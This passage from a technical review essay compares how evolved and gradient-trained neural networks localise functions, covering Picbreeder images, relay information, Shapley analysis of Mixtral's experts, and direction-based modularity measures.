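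An information analysis could also test one of Beer's conclusions about the agent that catches circles. He examined the activity of its interneurons and found no circle or corner detectors and no combination of interneurons that represented width, but he did not measure the information they carried jointly. Such information is easy to miss, as the exclusive-or pairs in Markov Brains show. Marstaller and colleagues' *R* would be a suitable measure because it excludes information already in the sensors. If *R* for the object's width stayed close to zero for all the interneurons together throughout the fall, Beer's conclusion would be much better supported. If *R* rose before the second reversal, the network would hold information about width when the agent begins to treat the two shapes differently.

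## Do the findings and methods carry over to networks trained by gradient descent?

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter a network's error, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce it. Evolution changes weights at random and keeps the networks that score best, without calculating how each weight affects the error.

Almost all large networks in use today are trained by gradient descent, which might arrange functions differently than evolution does. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami write that gradient descent recruits all the weights for a task, whereas evolution seems to produce modules automatically. They base this contrast on earlier work and evolved no networks for the paper. The evidence from evolved networks is less clear. Under a constant goal, Clune and colleagues' networks became much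 more modular only when selection penalized connections, and Hintze's evolved recurrent networks had representations spread widely across their nodes. A fair comparison needs an evolved network and one trained by gradient descent that produce the same behaviour.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent, using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the user chose one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT produced the next 15. Researchers can also draw a hidden neuron's activity at every pixel as a picture, which shows the neuron's response to every input.

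The researchers took three of the site's evolved networks, which generate pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rebuilt each network in conventional layers without changing what it computed, because training on the skull network's original, irregular wiring had failed in all three attempts. They then replaced each layered network's weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce its picture.

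The trained networks drew almost the same pictures as the evolved ones, but their hidden neurons looked very different. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained one, irregular patterns filled the hidden layers, and the image's left and right halves matched only at the output.

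Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. This resembles the smeared representations of the fifth section, but the emphasis is on what happens when a weight changes. Two formulas for a symmetrical pattern show the difference:

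$$f(x) = a\,|x| \qquad\qquad g(x) = b\,\max(0,x) + c\,\max(0,-x)$$

If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, the formulas give the same output for every *x*. Increasing *a* to 2 makes both sides steeper and preserves the symmetry. Increasing *b* to 2 changes only the right side.

Varying single weights in the real networks had similar effects. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually broke the symmetry or distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print but published the full set.

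They suspect that large language models have the same defect. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such errors are weak evidence about a network's interior, because they show only that the answer depended on something irrelevant. Correct answers don't show that the defect is gone, since the trained skull network had it and still gave the right output.

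### Evolution or the absence of a goal?

The comparison changes both the search method and the goal. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target and could follow whatever looked interesting, whereas gradient descent had to match one particular picture. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that helps to separate the two differences. When NEAT had to match Picbreeder images without human guidance, its networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals.

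| | Fixed target | People choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Larger networks, a possible sign of fracture | Regular, largely separate features |
| Gradient descent | Fractured and entangled | No established method |

Evolved controllers are usually selected for a single fixed objective. Ruppin's group, for example, selected agents in every generation for food eaten minus poison eaten. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations when an evolutionary algorithm optimises such an objective, so their result gives no reason to expect neatly separated functions in a controller just because it evolved.

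Picbreeder's users may also have selected for order directly, because people tend to like symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it. Selection for foraging would not favour symmetry directly in this way, because symmetrical activity patterns don't bring an agent food.

Later studies suggest that human choice, wiring and training penalties all matter. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the images. This version produced a skull network that was less fractured than Kumar and colleagues' trained one. Changing the new network's weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, but no weight controlled a feature such as the mouth or the eyes. The comparison is loose because the two networks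 drew different skulls and got their wiring in different ways.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wiring by keeping a Picbreeder network's sparse connections and retraining the other weights by gradient descent. Some symmetrical features appeared. They also repeatedly removed neurons from dense trained networks when a neuron's activity closely matched that of another in the same layer. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons became more regular. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so sparsity alone was not enough to make the neurons more regular.

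Do and colleagues measured the effect by changing each non-zero weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The share of weights that passed this test, meaning the object stayed the same, was highest at a particular number of layers, which differed between pictures. However, a weight with almost no influence also passes, so the score measures tolerance of changes more directly than it measures organisation.

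Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed what gradient descent minimises. Their method adds a second network that tries to compress the hidden neurons' activity and reconstruct it. The main network then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty for activity that is hard to compress. With this penalty, networks trained to draw the butterfly developed visibly more regular neurons. That is unsurprising, because regular patterns are easier to compress.

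Sheppard and colleagues ran a more informative test on arithmetic, training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on division modulo 97. Such a network can fit its training examples early but take tens of thousands of further steps to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With the new penalty and weight decay, which keeps weights small, the typical network solved at least 99% of new problems after about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. That count excludes the computation needed to train the second network. The result suggests that gradient descent can find more regular solutions without open-ended search, but not that those solutions put separate functions in separate neurons.

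### Following information through a digit classifier

Hintze and Adami's relay information measures how much of the link between a network's input and its answer passes through a chosen group of hidden neurons. Let *X*<sub>in</sub> be the correct label of the input, *X*<sub>out</sub> the network's answer, *Y<sub>R</sub>* the states of the chosen group and *Y*<sub>0</sub> the states of the other hidden neurons. Their definition is equivalent to

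$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}}\,|\,Y_0) - I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}}\,|\,Y_0,Y_R)$$

The first term is the information that the label and answer still share once the other neurons' states are known. The second is the information they still share once the group's states are known too, which is zero if the hidden neurons fully determine the answer.

Suppose a network has to report a random 0 or 1. If only one neuron carries the value, its relay information is 1 bit. Each neuron in an exclusive-or pair also has 1 bit, which ordinary mutual information misses. If two neurons hold identical copies of the value, each has 0 bits alone and the pair has 1 bit. This is true even if only one of them sends signals to the output, so the measure can give 0 bits for the neuron that the output depends on. Lesions are still needed to tell that neuron from its copy.

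Hintze and Adami applied the measure to networks with 20 hidden neurons that identify handwritten digits. They trained one network on all ten digits. For comparison, they trained ten small networks, each using two hidden neurons to recognise one digit, and joined them into a composite, so they knew which pair of neurons served each digit.

Twenty neurons form 1,048,575 possible groups. To avoid testing them all, the researchers started with the full set and repeatedly removed the neuron whose loss reduced the information least. This needs only 210 calculations. It took about 30 seconds for all ten digits, compared with 24 hours for testing every group. Fewer than 0.9% of groups carried more information than the ones this method found.

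The method correctly picked out the pairs in the composite network. In the ordinary network, the information about each digit was spread over many neurons, often redundantly. The researchers then silenced groups of neurons and tested whether relay information predicted the damage. A regression on relay information and group size explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. Relay information was a stronger predictor than group size in both networks.

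This comparison also weakens the idea that gradient descent inevitably spreads functions across a network. Both networks were trained by gradient descent, and the composite had separate functions because the researchers had separated its wiring and training tasks.

### Shapley values for experts and pixels

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the multi-perturbation Shapley analysis of the third section to larger trained networks. They first examined digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, where regularisation, a penalty on large weights, strongly affected where the function lay. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest contributions reduced accuracy to 50% without regularisation and to chance with it. In the regularised networks, removing the other 160 neurons had no effect.

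A weight penalty thus concentrates a trained network's function in fewer neurons, somewhat as a connection cost simplifies an evolved network's wiring. But the most important neurons in the regularised networks contributed to several digits, so they were not specialised in the first section's sense, even though the tasks were highly localised.

Dixit and colleagues then analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with tens of billions of parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight subnetworks called experts, and a routing network chooses which of them process each piece of text. The researchers calculated how much each of the 256 experts contributed to nine tasks: three kinds of arithmetic, identifying five languages, and naming capital cities.

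In the first six layers, mostly the same experts contributed to every task. In later layers, related tasks such as addition and subtraction still shared experts, but arithmetic, language and factual knowledge shared far fewer. One expert in an early layer contributed far more than the others. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference.

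The researchers also tested the arithmetic contributions on a different set of mathematical word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of them. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest contributions reduced accuracy by 14%, while removing the 40 with the highest reduced it to zero. The ranking therefore predicts which experts the model can do without, but it doesn't show that the top 40 are specialised for mathematics. Experts that contribute to every task can also rank highly, and without them the model may be unable to write a coherent answer.

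In a third experiment, Dixit and colleagues studied a face-generating network with 1,987 filters, units that each apply one pattern across an image. They calculated each filter's contribution to every pixel, which gave a map for each filter instead of a single number. Filters in the early layers contributed to large facial features and those in later layers to edges and textures, the reverse of the usual order in networks that classify images. The maps are easier to interpret than a single score, but someone still has to decide what feature each map shows.

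### Functions that belong to directions

All these methods measure what a neuron or a group of neurons contributes. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that a network can keep two functions separate without giving either its own neurons.

Two neurons could have activities *h*<sub>1</sub> = *a* + *b* and *h*<sub>2</sub> = *a* − *b*, where *a* sets an agent's speed and *b* its turning. The motors recover the commands as *a* = (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>)/2 and *b* = (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>)/2. If the speed is 3 and the turning is 1, the neurons' activities are 4 and 2.

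| Intervention | Neurons | Speed | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Silence neuron 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Silence neuron 2 | 4, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove what the neurons share | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the difference between them | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Silencing either neuron damages both functions. But if we plot the two neurons' activities against each other and rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis carries only speed and the other only turning. Removing the activity along one new axis abolishes the function it carries and leaves the other intact.

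Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity. Each one uses a transformation *Q* that turns the neurons' activities *h* into new coordinates:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

The coordinates *z<sub>A</sub>* should serve function *A*, *z<sub>B</sub>* should serve function *B*, and *z*<sub>rest</sub> contains everything else.

- **Unit-level modularity:** *Q* may only reorder the neurons, so each function must have its own.
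- **Orthogonal modularity:** *Q* may rotate the axes but must keep them at right angles, as in the example.
- **Linear modularity:** *Q* may also stretch and slant the axes, within a limit.

If *h*<sub>1</sub> were *a* + *b* and *h*<sub>2</sub> were *b*, no rotation could separate the functions completely, but axes that aren't perpendicular could. A network that is modular at one level is also modular at the levels below it in the list.

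The researchers train *Q* so that a simple readout from *z<sub>A</sub>* can solve task *A* and one from *z<sub>B</sub>* can solve task *B*. They then run the network on new trials with one set of coordinates held at zero. Their score is

$$D = \max\big(0,\; \min(\text{intended losses}) - \max(\text{unintended losses})\big)$$

When one task's coordinates are removed, the intended loss is the drop in accuracy on that task, and the unintended loss is the drop in accuracy on the other task.

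They tested continuous-time recurrent networks, the same general type that Beer and others evolved, but with 256 neurons. In one experiment, ten networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave scores near zero, but slanted axes separated the tasks:

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
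|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion coordinates | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour coordinates | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| The rest | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The intended losses average 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended losses average 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger unintended loss from the smaller intended one gives a score of about 0.28 (0.314 − 0.036). The separation is partial because the remaining coordinates matter to both tasks.

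Another experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks. The table gives the scores for two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus as their response function and others used tanh. Softplus can rise without limit but never becomes negative, while tanh levels off at −1 and +1.

| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
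|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An analysis of single neurons would find modules in the softplus network and none in the tanh network, although both keep these tasks fairly separate. Every rotation is also available at the linear level, so the small fall from 0.73 to 0.70 shows that the search for *Q* is imperfect.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls because a flexible transformation might produce a separation that the network lacks. In the motion and colour networks, random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on average, and transformations trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. In the 11-task networks, pairs of tasks that share a computation never scored above about 0.05. These controls are good evidence that the separation comes from the networks.

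The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated content from style in vision models and grammar from meaning in language models, again with better results from slanted axes than from single units. But they tested the separation by checking which images or sentences had similar coordinates, not by removing coordinates and measuring behaviour. Their results show that the information is separable, but not that either kind of processing would survive the loss of the other.

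Kumar and colleagues looked for hidden order in their trained skull network by switching to the axes along which activity varied most and by varying weights in random directions, but found little improvement. Random transformations also failed in Saha and colleagues' networks, but a trained transformation succeeded. Kumar and colleagues' tests therefore make hidden order less likely without ruling it out.

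### What this means for evolved agents

A finding that a single neuron controls a function, as the command neuron does, still holds, because modularity at the level of single neurons is the strictest kind. The negative findings need more careful interpretation. Ruppin's group found no single neuron that switched modes in foragers with food in the middle of the arena, but a combination of neurons could still have acted as a switch. Similarly, Godin-Dubois and colleagues found neurons that responded in both of a robot's roles, but the roles could still have used different directions in the neurons' combined activity.

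Agents with continuous-time networks would be the easiest to re-examine. A researcher could evolve a network with more neurons than two behaviours need, train *Q* on recordings of both, and remove each set of coordinates while the agent behaves. Controls are especially important in small networks, because a few trials might be easy to separate by chance. The test should also fail when the two behaviours share a computation, as catching circles and balancing a pole partly did in Candadai and Izquierdo's agent.

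The method works less well on binary networks. Removing a direction could leave a neuron at 0.5 when its only possible states are 0 and 1. Linear axes also cannot isolate a bit that a Markov Brain encodes as the exclusive-or of two neurons, because no straight line separates the pair's states that stand for 0 (00 and 11) from those that stand for 1 (01 and 10).

Shapley values could also be calculated for directions instead of neurons. Three sets of coordinates give only eight combinations of intact and removed sets, so every combination could be tested. Testing them all would guard against the paradoxical effects that can make a double dissociation based on single lesions misleading.

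### Obstacles in large networks

Large networks are difficult to analyse even with methods that avoid testing every group of neurons. Hintze and Adami estimate that their shortcut could analyse 1,000 neurons in about 24 hours, but this estimate doesn't account for the amount of data needed. Even if each neuron has only two states, 1,000 neurons have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible combinations, and the researchers had 60,000 training images. If nearly every image produces its own combination, the digit will seem perfectly predictable from the neurons outside a group, and the group's relay information will appear to be zero.

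Lesioning many combinations also takes a lot of computation. Sampling 1,000 orderings of Fakhar and Hilgetag's 51 connections takes about 51,000 tests of a tiny network. Sampling as many orderings of Mixtral's 256 experts would take about 256,000 tests of a much larger model, each with enough questions to measure accuracy. Treating whole experts as units keeps the number of tests manageable, but each expert contains well over 100 million weights, so the analysis locates a function only roughly.

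Training a transformation *Q* avoids most of these lesions, but *Q* has *N*² entries for *N* neurons, which is 65,536 for 256 neurons and 100 million for 10,000. The researcher must also choose in advance which two functions to separate, and even eleven tasks form 55 pairs.

Finally, a foraging agent has one score, but a language model produces text for many purposes, so researchers have to choose which tasks to test. Their choice determines which functions they can find. Dixit and colleagues could look for experts in arithmetic because their tasks included sums. Accuracy on a task can also fall for reasons unrelated to the function of interest. If a lesioned model fails to name a capital city, the lesion may have removed the fact, or it may have impaired the processing of the question or the production of the answer.
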